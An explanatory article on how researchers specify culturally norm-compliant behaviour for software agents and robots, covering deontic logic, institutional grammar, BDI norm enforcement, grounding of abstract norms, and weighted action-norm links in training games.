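# Specifying norm-compliant agent behaviour by linking actions to cultural norms

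## What is a cultural norm, and when does an agent comply with one?

In computer science, an agent is a program that perceives a situation and chooses actions in it. Examples include a video game character, a care robot, and a chat assistant that can send e-mail on its owner's behalf. People judge agents by their manners as well as their results, and manners differ from place to place. For example, people greet a new acquaintance with a bow in Japan and more often with a handshake in Germany. Specifying norm-compliant behaviour means telling the agent which actions follow the local rules and which break them, in a form it can use to choose its next action. Researchers have tried logical rules, tables of numbers, general values and, more recently, language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text and can judge an action from a description). Each method assumes a view of what a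 norm is, and these views differ.

### Who needs norms

Social scientists need norm-following agents for agent-based models, which simulate a society by running many simple agents and watching what results. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. An agent that cares only about money accepts any positive offer, whereas people reject offers as high as 40% of the sum. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared four kinds of simulated player with data from human experiments. Human proposers in the first round demanded 562 out of 1,000 on average. One kind of simulated player learned to maximise its money, one acted on values, one acted on norms, and the last was a population in which some agents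 followed values and the rest followed norms. The mixed population fell inside the 95% confidence interval of human behaviour more often than the others did. It did not reproduce how human responders change over ten rounds, so the result is evidence that norms help a simulation match averages, but it is little evidence about how people learn.

Game designers want characters to follow cultural norms for a different reason. Al-Saleh and Romano (2015), in *Culturally Appropriate Behavior in Virtual Agents*, assume that a character is more believable when its behaviour fits its culture. For example, a character that follows Japanese culture would greet people with a bow, and one that follows a Western culture would shake hands. Traum, in *Models of Culture for Virtual Human Conversation*, describes training games in which a learner talks to simulated people from another culture. If the learner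 forgets the small talk before a business meeting or keeps sunglasses on, the characters may react badly and the mission may fail.

Robots and assistants that work among real people also need norms. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot on its first day in a care home, where nobody has written down where to walk without disturbing the residents, when one may change the television channel, or how people line up for snacks. In a multi-agent system, where several agents act in one shared environment, the agents also need norms to keep out of each other's way.

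### Norms, and things that look like norms

A norm is a social rule about what is "appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden" for members of a community in different situations (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020).

A value is broader than a norm. It is something people hold important, such as modesty or generosity, and norms serve it. Respect for one's host is a value, and the norm that serves it is bowing in Osaka and offering a hand in Karlsruhe. Someone who moves from one city to the other can keep the value and change the gesture. This fits what Mercuur and colleagues found in their simulations, where values worked as the static part of an agent's behaviour and norms as the part that changed.

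Laws differ from social norms mainly in where they come from. A legislature writes a law and can amend it, but no one is in charge of writing or amending a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports the argument that this makes norms hard to govern with, since there is no simple way to change one on purpose. Some rules are both laws and norms, such as which side of the road to drive on.

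Conventions are the harder case, because the greeting looks like one. The philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people gain by matching their actions and have more than one way to do so. *Convention for One* (2026) describes this as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Suppose two people meet, and each gets 1 if the greetings match and 0 if one bows into the other's outstretched hand:

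| | Other bows | Other offers hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Bow** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Offer hand** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither person gains by switching alone, and both have the same payoffs in the table. But if nine people in ten offer a hand, offering a hand earns 0.9 on average and bowing earns 0.1, so a self-interested person will offer a hand.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms, following a convention serves a person's immediate interest, but following a social norm almost never does. For example, a guest in a hurry would save time by skipping the greeting, but people would still think the guest rude.

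A greeting is probably both a convention and a norm. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. Once everybody shakes hands, each person can see that others expect and prefer a handshake and will think worse of anyone who refuses. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could keep up a convention without ever regarding it as a norm. If greetings are only conventions, someone building an agent can simply count what people do, but if they are norms, the builder also has to find out what people approve of.

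What people commonly do often differs from what they think they ought to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition includes both: people follow a social norm because they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Nearly everybody brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did, so an agent that identified norms by counting how many people do something would mistake this habit for a norm. Gilbert gives the opposite example of circles in which one ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, but hardly anyone does. People also misjudge each other's approval. In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An agent that learned the norm by asking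 landlords about other landlords would get their attitudes wrong, though it might still learn the expectations they act on.

Simulation builders do not always distinguish between what people do and what they expect others to do. Mercuur and colleagues say a norm exists for a person who perceives that others do something *or* expect it. This simplification is reasonable for modelling how people divide money in a laboratory, but riskier for modelling etiquette.

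### What makes a norm cultural

A cultural norm holds in one cultural group and may be absent or reversed in another. There are hundreds of definitions of culture, and Traum uses one that is convenient for programmers, in which a culture is a set of rules that a group commonly knows and orients itself towards. The group can be a nation, an occupation, a neighbourhood or a family. One person belongs to many such groups at once, so a Japanese surgeon in Berlin has at least three sets of rules to draw on.

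*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers a test that separates norms from other regularities. Members must maintain a norm by reacting to one another, and the norm must be one of several outcomes that similar communities could have settled on. Animals in a dry region that all drink at one pool fail the first condition, because the landscape explains their behaviour and no animal has to enforce it. Trading firms that race to be faster do push each other, but they fail the second condition because the race can end only at the highest speed the technology allows. Greetings fit the test, since they share a common structure across cultures but differ widely in form.

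Sharecropping is a good example of a cultural norm. In data from more than 300 Indian villages, nearly all sharecroppers within a village split the harvest on the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops, but it does not determine the shares. An agent therefore cannot work out the local terms from soil and rainfall. Somebody has to supply them, or the agent has to learn them from the villagers.

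In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms for behaviour in familiar situations, such as in an office or a park. Societies that put more moral weight on care and liberty were more permissive overall, but stricter about behaviour that people thought had bad consequences in the given situation. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had generally loosened but had tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts, so a description of a culture goes out of date. Such a description may also need less detail than the differences between societies suggest. A summary from the researchers' side, Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), describes the similarities as much greater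 than the differences.

Even within one culture, the norms that apply depend on the context, meaning features of the situation such as the place, the people's roles and relationship, and who is watching. A rule like "people bow" is therefore too crude. *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot* (Trovato, Zecca and colleagues, 2015) reduces context to location, gender, relative power and social distance (close, acquaintance or stranger) for choosing a gesture. The humanoid robot ARMAR-IIIb started with a table of Japanese habits from the sociological literature, covering bows, nods, handshakes, raised hands and hugs, and then greeted 18 Germans in 30 encounters. After each encounter, the participant rated how appropriate the greeting was for that context and, if the rating was middling or worse, named a better one. The ratings changed the weights in the table.

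By the end, the handshake had replaced the bow in many contexts but not all, and a few hugs had appeared. By the team's measure of squared differences, the final table was 0.324 from one they had built from German sociology and 0.636 from the Japanese table the robot started with. The questionnaire measured which greetings were considered appropriate, not how often people used them. An operator typed in the context, so the robot never had to work out whether it was facing a stranger or a superior.

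### Why a goal is not enough

Suppose an agent's goal is to open a conversation with a host who will talk whether or not the agent greets them. Reaching the goal is worth 10, and a planner subtracts 1 for the time and effort of a bow or a handshake. It scores the bow at 9, the handshake at 9 and no greeting at 10. These scores give no reason to prefer one greeting over the other, and a small reason to skip both.

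Li and colleagues write the missing piece as a penalty. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λω, where ω is 1 if the action broke the norm and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 4 the invented numbers above become:

| Action | Goal only | Where people bow | Where people shake hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bow | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Handshake | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| No greeting | 10 | 6 | 6 |

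Now the same planner bows in one place and shakes hands in the other. All the cultural knowledge is in ω, and the arithmetic does not specify where ω comes from.

NormGym, the test environment that Li and colleagues built, shows the same thing at larger scale. A newcomer runs errands in a simulated café or shop among other agents who all follow an invented rule, such as which exit to use or what shape a queue must take. A planner without access to the rule completed 100% of its tasks but 0% without a violation, as expected, because the researchers designed every test so that the shortest path breaks the rule. Once it had the rule, the same planner scored 100% on both measures, so it had lacked information rather than skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, was given the true rule and completed 90.7% of tasks without a violation in layouts of the kind used for learning. In the remaining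 cases, roughly one in ten, it had the rule but still broke it or failed the task.

The specification problem therefore has three parts:

1. Represent the norm. Someone or something has to state that in this culture, in this kind of situation, one greets a host with a bow. The statement may be a formal obligation or prohibition, a number or a sentence.
2. Connect actions to it. The agent has a list of things it can do, such as "bend torso 30 degrees" or "extend right arm", and something must tell it which of these uphold the norm and which break it, for instance a signed link between action and norm.
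3. Use the connection when choosing. The agent must let the norm count against its other reasons, including haste and other norms.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) similarly divides the work of a norm-capable agent into identifying the relevant norms, detecting compliance or violation, and deciding whether to follow the norms. These parts can fail separately. "Show respect to your host" is a good statement of a standard, but it doesn't specify what a robot should do with its right arm.

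### Complying, and being unable to do otherwise

An agent complies when it acts as the applicable norms require, whatever its motive. If a norm requires bowing, an agent that bows to avoid a penalty complies, and so does one that bows to copy the person in front.

To follow a norm, an agent must be able to break it. A game character whose only greeting animation is a bow doesn't follow the Japanese norm of bowing, although in Japan nobody could tell it from an agent that does. In Germany it would still bow, because the norm never had any part in producing the bow. Li and colleagues design for this by keeping actions that violate the norm executable and penalising them publicly afterwards, so that a newcomer cannot infer what the community permits from what the environment allows.

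Blocking a forbidden action outright may be the right choice where a violation would be catastrophic, but it has drawbacks. If local norms forbid touching strangers, a robot that cannot touch them will let an elderly man fall when he stumbles. Researchers cannot study violations in a simulation where nobody can break a norm, and learners gain very little from a training game in which they cannot give offence.

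Systems whose agents can break norms usually need sanctions, which are penalties or rewards for breaking or keeping a norm. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes older multi-agent systems in which special "guardian" agents watched the others and could fine or exclude offenders, or in which the agents policed one another. But sanctions are a poor way to define a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms points out that some norms carry no sanctions, and that people often conform even when they are anonymous and almost certain not to get caught. An agent may also accept the penalty if breaking the norm still scores higher. In the greeting example, lowering λ from 4 to 0.5 gives silence a score of 9.5 and the correct greeting a score of 9, so the agent deliberately skips the greeting, even though it has represented the norm and connected its actions to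 it correctly.

Many of the agents that researchers have given norms are BDI agents, which have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true (this is Kyoto, the woman at the door is the host). Desires are the states it would like to bring about, such as a conversation with her. Intentions are the plans it has committed to, such as walking up, bowing and speaking. A designer can put a norm in more than one of these places. The agent cannot break a norm that acts as a filter and deletes every plan without a bow, but it can break one that is added as a desire if a stronger desire outweighs it.

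## How is a norm written as a rule a program can check?

Researchers on multi-agent systems have often written norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its basic operator is O, for "it ought to be that". If b stands for "the guest bows", O b is an obligation to bow. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) defines the other notions using O. Bowing is forbidden if the guest ought not to bow (O ¬b), permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O ¬b), and optional if the guest has no obligation to bow or not to bow.

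The textbook system, Standard Deontic Logic, has two axioms that cause problems later. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, so if O b holds, O ¬b does not. Under axiom K, if it ought to be that b implies c, and b ought to be, then c ought to be. No axiom allows b to be inferred from O b, because someone may fail to perform an obligatory bow. Obligation differs in this way from necessity, since whatever is necessary is also true.

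Many programs don't list permissions separately. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a planning system in which everything is permitted unless a norm prohibits it. This saves work, but it also permits any action the designer forgot to prohibit. If the designer left out the norm about clean floors, for example, the robot may roll across the tatami on dirty wheels.

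### The parts of a usable rule

A program cannot check O b as it stands, because the formula omits who ought to bow, when, and what happens if they don't. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, broke such statements into five parts. The name ADICO comes from the initials of the parts, except that the I is the second letter of "aim". Here is the Japanese greeting in that form:

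| Part | Question | Bowing norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who? | A guest |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | must |
| Aim | Do what? | bow to the host |
| Conditions | When and where? | on first meeting, in Japan, before sitting down |
| Or else | What follows otherwise? | (empty) |

The last row is empty on purpose. In this grammar, a statement with all five parts is a rule, one without an Or else is a norm, and one that also lacks a Deontic is a shared strategy. Watkins and Westphal (2015) repeat Ostrom's examples of each in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*. The rule is that villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or the owner pays a fine. The norm is that whoever uses the microwave must clean up the mess. The shared strategy is that the person who placed a phone call calls back if the line drops. A guest who fails to bow may feel ashamed,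 and the host may think less of them, but these are emotional sanctions, and an Or else normally needs a tangible penalty that the group has agreed on and somebody enforces.

Crawford and Ostrom's distinction between norms and rules also applies to language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that a prompt can tell an agent what it "must" do without any formal "Or else", which makes the instruction a norm. Adding an enforced penalty turns it into a rule.

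Somebody has to carry out the penalty, so an "Or else" is a second statement with its own actor and action. In *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, Frantz and Siddiki (2020) give a chain in which organic farmers must follow the regulations, or else certifiers must suspend or revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. A game designer who writes "or else the host ends the meeting" therefore also has to write a rule for the host.

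Frantz and Siddiki also divide Conditions into two kinds. An activation condition determines whether the statement applies, and an execution constraint qualifies how the actor must perform the action. In the greeting, "on first meeting, in Japan" is an activation condition and "before sitting down" is an execution constraint. A program that confuses them will give the wrong verdict, because the norm does not apply to a guest meeting the host for the tenth time, but a guest who sits down before bowing at a first meeting has broken it.

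A planning program needs the timing as numbers. Shams and colleagues write a norm as five items: obligation or prohibition, the action that activates it, the action it concerns, a deadline, and a penalty. The greeting could be ⟨obligation, meet host, bow, 2, 4⟩, with a deadline of 2 and a penalty of 4. If the robot starts to meet the host at time 3 and this takes one unit of time, the norm becomes active at 4 and the deadline is 4 + 2 = 6. A bow that starts at 4 or 5 complies, and one that starts at 6 is a violation. If the norm were a prohibition, starting a bow at 4 or 5 would be a violation and starting one at 6 would comply. The norm does not specify who must bow, because the system plans for a single agent.

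### How a BDI agent uses the rule

In an agent-based model the agent may need only a short loop. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes one in which an agent looks at a shared resource and at its neighbours, checks its rulebook (for example, "must not harvest more than 5 units"), weighs whether to comply, and revises its rules after seeing the outcome. A BDI agent has more places where a norm can act. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, built a language for such agents, in which the greeting might look like this:

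```
norm greet: in(japan) & first_meeting(H)
  -> obligation(robot, present(H), bowed_to(H), '5 seconds')
  if unfulfilled: offence(H).

sanction-rule offence(H): not emergency(H)
  -> sanction(robot, lower_rating).
```

The four items in the obligation are the agent, a condition that must go on holding, the state to bring about, and the deadline. A robot at the door in Osaka would use the norm as follows:

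1. Detect. The robot recognises Ms Tanaka as a host it has not met, and stores this as a belief. The belief matches the norm's condition, so the engine that interprets the norms adds an active obligation to the robot's beliefs.
2. Choose a plan. The robot knows two ways to open a conversation, speaking at once or bowing first. The new obligation triggers or favours the plan with the bow.
3. Act. If the robot bows within five seconds, the obligation becomes fulfilled. If the time runs out, it becomes unfulfilled. If Ms Tanaka leaves first, it becomes inactive and nobody has done anything wrong.
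4. Incur a sanction. If the obligation is unfulfilled and Ms Tanaka is not having an emergency, the engine produces a sanction against the robot.

BDI designs, which Yan and colleagues survey, differ most in the second step. The NoA architecture deletes actions that violate a norm the agent has adopted. Normative AgentSpeak(L) changes the plan library, creating plans when an obligation arrives and suppressing those that contain a forbidden action. BOID agents keep obligations beside their desires and settle conflicts by a fixed order of priority, so a designer can make an agent selfish by ranking desires first or socially responsible by ranking obligations first. Nu-BDI marks each step of a plan that a norm affects, ranks the plans, and picks the one that violates the norms least. If its waist motor failed so it could not bow, the Nu-BDI robot would still speak to Ms Tanaka, while a robot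 that discards every plan without a bow would not.

In the fourth step, the engine only computes that a sanction is due. Another agent or the environment has to impose it. In Yan and colleagues' example, an agent named Alice misses a three-second deadline and the engine issues a fine of 20. The fine activates a second norm, under which Bob has two seconds to collect ten times that amount, 200. If Bob fails, the engine issues a sanction to remove him from the system.

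### Preventing violations or punishing them

Yan and colleagues call enforcement *regimented* when the system prevents agents from breaking a norm, and *regulated* when agents can break it but face consequences. A planner treats a regimented norm as a hard constraint on plans and a regulated norm as a penalty on plans that break it.

Shams and colleagues' earthquake scenario illustrates the difference between regimented and regulated agents. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The camp needs a shelter, but a norm forbids building one within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. A plan's score is the value of the goals it reaches minus the penalties for the norms it breaks. If the team will lose the camp unless it builds now, a plan that breaks the ban scores 25 + 18 − 5 = 38, and one that keeps it scores 25. A regimented agent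 has to follow the ban, whereas a regulated agent chooses the higher-scoring plan and builds during the aftershocks.

Whether breaking the ban is sensible depends on what the ban is for. If it protects the builders from falling masonry, a penalty of 5 is too low. With a penalty of 20, the forbidden plan would score 23 and the agent would wait. Regulation thus gives the agent a choice, but the designer has to find a penalty that reflects the harm, which regimentation does not require.

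### Which movements count as showing respect?

The rules so far name bowing directly. For a more abstract norm, such as "show respect to the host", someone also has to state which movements and utterances count as showing respect, a step researchers call grounding.

The idea of "counting as" comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Governing Governance* (2017) uses the example of a piece of paper that counts as money and so gives its holder the power to buy things. Similarly, bending at the waist counts as a greeting only when a community treats it as one.

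*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) uses three layers to separate abstract norms from the physical world. The *institution* contains roles, acts, artifacts (the things involved) and norms. The *domain* contains the actual agents, their behaviours, objects, and variables such as a robot's position. The *grounding* maps roles to agents, acts to behaviours and artifacts to objects.

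A robot named Robby has to get a pack of batteries from a simulated store with 13 items on sale. The store institution requires the buyer to take the intended goods and no others, to pay at the pay place, and to get the goods before paying. Nothing in the institution refers to robots or batteries. The grounding maps the buyer to Robby, the act of getting goods to his behaviour "pick", and the goods to the batteries. If the designers ground "goods" to a box instead, the same norm requires Robby to take the box.

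The greeting works the same way:

| Layer | Osaka | Karlsruhe |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | must(Guest, ShowRespect, Host) | must(Guest, ShowRespect, Host) |
| Grounding | Guest: the robot; ShowRespect: bend torso; Host: Ms Tanaka | Guest: the robot; ShowRespect: extend right arm; Host: Mr Weber |
| Domain | whether "bend torso" is active at each moment | whether "extend right arm" is active at each moment |

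A program checks compliance by examining the record of how the domain's variables changed over time and classing each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. Tomic and colleagues use these verdicts as rewards when training a robot, but a program can also use them just to judge behaviour. The verdict depends on the exact definition of "must". In Tomic and colleagues' basic version, an agent fulfils the norm if it activates, at least once, a behaviour that counts as the act. This version ignores the third item in the brackets, so a robot that bows to something other than the host still fulfils must(Guest, ShowRespect, Host). To rule this out, the designer has to choose a stricter operator. Tomic and colleagues define one that requires the right object and another that requires the right place.

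A grounding must also be an action the agent's body can perform. A robot with no waist joint cannot bow from the waist, so it can fill the role of guest in Osaka only if its designer grounds respect in something it can do, such as lowering its head, and the hosts accept the substitute.

This arrangement saves work when two cultures share a norm but use different gestures for it, because the designer replaces the grounding and keeps the institution. If one culture lacks the norm or has the opposite one, the designer has to rewrite the institution.

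### What to do after breaking a norm

Etiquette includes many rules for putting things right, such as apologising for being late. Philosophers call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*, because they apply only once somebody has failed in another duty. They are surprisingly hard to write down. Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version about a broken promise. A late dinner guest gives the same puzzle. Let t stand for "the guest is on time" and a for "the guest apologises for being late":

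1. The guest ought to be on time: O t.
2. It ought to be that if the guest is on time, the guest does not apologise: O(t → ¬a).
3. If the guest is not on time, the guest ought to apologise: ¬t → O a.
4. The guest is not on time: ¬t.

These four sentences are consistent in ordinary language but contradict each other in Standard Deontic Logic. By axiom K, lines 1 and 2 give O ¬a, so the guest ought not to apologise. Lines 3 and 4 give O a, so the guest ought to apologise. Axiom D does not allow O a and O ¬a to hold together.

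Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but the guest still ought to apologise and ought not to. The two obligations also combine into O(a ∧ ¬a). Since anything follows from a contradiction, a program would conclude that the guest ought to perform every action, including ones unrelated to the apology.

Rewriting the sentences doesn't work either. If line 3 becomes O(¬t → a), it follows from line 1 alone and adds no information. The opposite, O(¬t → ¬a), also follows from line 1, so the rules give the program no basis for choosing an apology. If line 2 becomes t → O ¬a instead, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true in logic. The set is now consistent, but it still implies O(t ∧ a), an obligation to be on time and to apologise for being late.

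A better approach is to make the condition part of the obligation. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes logics with a two-place operator, O(a | ¬t), for "an apology is obligatory given lateness". Some of these logics rank possible situations from better to worse. In this example, the best is being on time and not apologising, the next best is being late and apologising, and the worst is being late and saying nothing. An apology is obligatory given lateness because the agent apologises in the best situation where it is late.

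José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal from actual obligations. Ideally the guest ought to be on time and not apologise, but a guest who is late actually ought to apologise. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the system leaves it unclear which of the two should guide action. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead accepts only obligations that are consistent with the known facts. Once the guest's lateness is a known fact, the program no longer derives that the guest ought to be on time, so it doesn't derive that the guest ought not to apologise.

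Working systems often avoid the puzzle by separating the obligations in time. In Yan and colleagues' language, the obligation to arrive by seven is active until seven and then becomes unfulfilled. A second norm can start at that point and require the apology, so the two obligations are never active together. This fails when the second duty applies during the violation. In Forrester's paradox, one ought not to kill, but one who kills ought to kill gently. A milder example is that a guest should not interrupt the host, but a guest who does interrupt should do so politely. The guest has to be polite while interrupting, so a deadline cannot separate the two duties.

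### Strengths and weaknesses of rules

The main strength of rules is that people can read them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* calls such a system a "glass box" because its developers can inspect and edit the rules and trace the reasoning step by step. If the robot in Osaka breaks the bowing norm, its developer can find out whether it didn't recognise Ms Tanaka, whether the norm's condition was too narrow, or whether the bow came after six seconds. Developers can also prove that a program follows its model, as Shams and colleagues did by showing that theirs finds all the plans the model defines and no others. This proof guarantees that the program applies its norms correctly, but the norms may still not match any real culture.

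Getting the norms right takes a lot of manual work. Watkins and Westphal had 80 interviews with people who restore woodland around Chicago, and wanted to extract the rules, norms and strategies in ADICO form. The interviewees told anecdotes about how things get done rather than listing them, and parts of a single norm could turn up in different interviews. The usual method of tagging passages in software failed, so the researchers read the transcripts and wrote the statements out themselves. On a first batch they agreed on 80% of the statements, a strong score for such work, but each of the others was on only one reader's list until they discussed it.

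Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that finding the reasons that cancel a norm, and the further reasons that restore it, may be even harder than writing the norm itself. For example, a robot carrying hot tea need not bow, unless there is a table where it can put the tray down. Alcaraz also finds that rule-based methods work poorly in large and uncertain environments. A robot may, for example, be only 70% sure that the woman at the door is the host, but first_meeting(H) has to be either true or false.

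The verdicts are also all-or-nothing. If only a bow counts as respect, a robot that nods gets the same verdict as one that turns its back. If the designer lets a nod count too, it gets the same verdict as a deep bow. Yan and colleagues met this problem in their case study, a control system for a plant that fills yogurt bottles. A bottle's fill level is either within the permitted range or outside it, but a near miss and a half-empty bottle call for different responses. They therefore measured how far off the fill level was, recorded earlier violations, and used both to choose the sanction. The norm itself remained a yes-or-no test, with degree represented by numbers that the designers attached to it. They had not yet tried the system on the real plant.

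## How are actions given positive and negative links to norms?

The shortest way to specify cultural behaviour is a table that lists one action for each culture and occasion, such as a bow for greetings in Japan. Al-Saleh and Romano call such entries social interaction rules. One system in their review uses these rules to set how close Anglo-American, Spanish-speaking Mexican and Arab characters stand, where they look and when they take turns speaking. Such a table is quick to write and may be enough for background characters in a street scene.

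The table is not enough once somebody else acts. Suppose a visitor puts a bottle of whisky on the desk of a police captain in Iraq. The table contains the captain's greeting but no reaction to whisky. A designer could add a frown for that case, but the frown would not affect the rest of the meeting, because the table doesn't connect it to anything the captain values. The table also can't represent a gift that is welcome as a gift but offensive as alcohol. Like a yes-or-no rule, it includes no alternative if the robot in Osaka cannot bow.

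An action-norm link has a sign that shows whether an action upholds or breaks a norm, and a number that shows how strongly. The table lacks this information. One action can be linked to several norms, and an agent can use the links to judge others' actions and choose its own.

### Actions, effects and states

The Culturally-Affected Behavior project (CAB) at the University of Southern California developed this idea for military training games. The trainee plays an American negotiator who needs help from a local official, such as a police captain who could sort out a problem at a market. The trainee picks actions from menus, such as talking about family or offering a gift, and the official reacts.

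Solomon, Hays and colleagues, in *Evaluating a Framework for Representing Cultural Norms for Human Behavior Models*, write each link as a triple of an action (which they call a task), a signed effect and a state:

("give-alcohol", −0.95, "agent's-view-that-agent-is-observant-of-Islam")

The agent is the captain, and the state is how observant a Muslim he considers himself to be. States of this kind serve as norms in CAB. The triple assigns a number to a rule such as "if X drinks alcohol, then X is not observant of Islam", which the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade called a constitutive rule. It resembles Searle's "counting as" rules, since drinking counts as failing to be observant. Another triple gives showing the captain a picture of one's wife in Western clothing an effect of −0.5 on his respect for modesty, about half as large as the negative effect of drinking alcohol on his observance.

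Besides the effect, the specification includes a utility for each state. This is set in the culture model, the file that holds one culture's norms, weights and links. The utility is positive if people in that culture want the state to hold and negative if they want to avoid it. A state contributes its utility multiplied by how strongly the agent believes the state holds.

Bulitko, Solomon and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Culturally & Emotionally Affected Behavior*, work through a case in which the negotiator can offer the police money or new uniforms with khaki shorts. The links form a small matrix:

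| | Give financial aid | Give uniforms with shorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Community is helped** | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| **Respectful of modesty** | 0 | −0.5 |

The calculation for the shorts has three steps:

1. Look up the effects of the chosen action: +0.4 on helping the community and −0.5 on modesty.
2. Add them to the captain's current beliefs. His belief that the community is helped rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and his belief that he respects modesty falls from 0.9 to 0.4.
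3. Multiply the new beliefs by the utilities, here 300 and 250, and add up: 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 250 = 280.

By the same arithmetic, the total before the gift was 0.2 × 300 + 0.9 × 250 = 285. The uniforms add 120 for the community and subtract 125 for modesty, so accepting them lowers the captain's total by 5. A yes-or-no norm against shorts would also rule out this offer, but it would still do so if the offer helped the community far more. With links, raising the effect on the community from +0.4 to +0.5 would turn the loss of 5 into a gain of 25.

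Sources differ on what the number in a triple measures. Solomon and colleagues call it an effect probability, which would make −0.95 a 95% chance that the gift counts against the captain's observance. Bulitko and colleagues add the number directly to a belief, which makes it the size of the change in that belief. An expert filling in the file needs to know which is meant, because "almost every Iraqi Sunni would object" is a different claim from "an Iraqi Sunni would object very strongly".

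The alcohol triple also makes an unstated change to D'Andrade's rule. Under the rule, a person who drinks becomes less observant, but in the triple the captain becomes less observant in his own eyes when the visitor gives him alcohol, even if he refuses it. The triple therefore treats offering, accepting and drinking as one action. A more careful model would give the offer a smaller effect and reserve the −0.95 for drinking.

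### A bottle for Farid and a bottle for Fritz

*Modeling of Culturally Affected Human Behavior* (van Lent, Core and colleagues, 2008) describes a system in which every norm has a weight and a degree. The weight reflects the norm's importance in the culture, and the degree reflects how far the agent feels that the current situation supports or challenges the norm. The agent's comfort with the situation is the sum of each norm's weight multiplied by its degree.

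The two characters are Farid, an Iraqi police officer, and Fritz, a German one. Farid has a high weight for being observant of Islam. Fritz has a weight of zero for it, so alcohol itself doesn't bother him. But if he has a high weight for not being corrupt, he may see any gift as an attempted bribe.

The table below puts numbers on the example. Solomon and colleagues supply the −0.95, and all the other numbers are illustrative.

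| Norm | Effect of the bottle | Farid's weight | Farid's result | Fritz's weight | Fritz's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observant of Islam | −0.95 | 0.9 | −0.855 | 0 | 0 |
| Not corrupt | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Familiar with the visitor | +0.3 | 0.4 | +0.12 | 0.4 | +0.12 |
| **Change in comfort** | | | **−0.885** | | **−0.28** |

Both officers are less comfortable than before. Nearly all of Farid's discomfort comes from religion, while all of Fritz's comes from the suspicion of bribery. Giving expensive chocolates instead of whisky would therefore reduce Farid's discomfort but not Fritz's.

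Fritz's reaction depends heavily on the designer's guess at his weight for not being corrupt. If that weight is 0.1 instead of 0.8, the bribery row shrinks to −0.05 and the total becomes +0.07, so the bottle is now a friendly gesture. The total changes sign at a weight of 0.24, so Fritz is mildly pleased at 0.2 and mildly offended at 0.3. Even an expert on German police culture probably could not say which of these is right.

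Van Lent and colleagues write that when the player offers Farid alcohol, the "weight" of his norm against alcohol decreases. By their own definitions, the degree must decrease instead. If an offence lowered the weight from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, the observance row would come to −0.19 instead of −0.855, and being offered whisky would make Farid object to it less. It would also change his culture, because this system uses the weights to define him as Iraqi.

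A weighted sum can count the same offence twice when two of its norms overlap. In the example from van Lent and colleagues, Farid has one norm for being observant of Islam and another for avoiding alcohol, and they say that a high weight on observance requires a high weight on avoiding alcohol. If a designer adds the alcohol norm to the table with the same weight and effect as observance, Farid's total drops from −0.885 to −1.74, even though the visitor's action, bringing one bottle, is the same. A designer who includes both norms has to divide the weight between them to avoid this.

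Because the contributions add up, enough pleasant small talk could also outweigh the bottle, though a devout man may not see it that way.

### What the captain thinks the visitor thinks

People also care about what an action implies about them. CAB models this with states that represent what the character believes the player believes, such as "agent's-view-of-the-participant's-view-that-community-is-helped" (the participant is the human player). Solomon and colleagues take the idea from theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to other people. They also use these states to model stereotypes, since people who know nothing about a stranger often rely on ideas about the stranger's culture.

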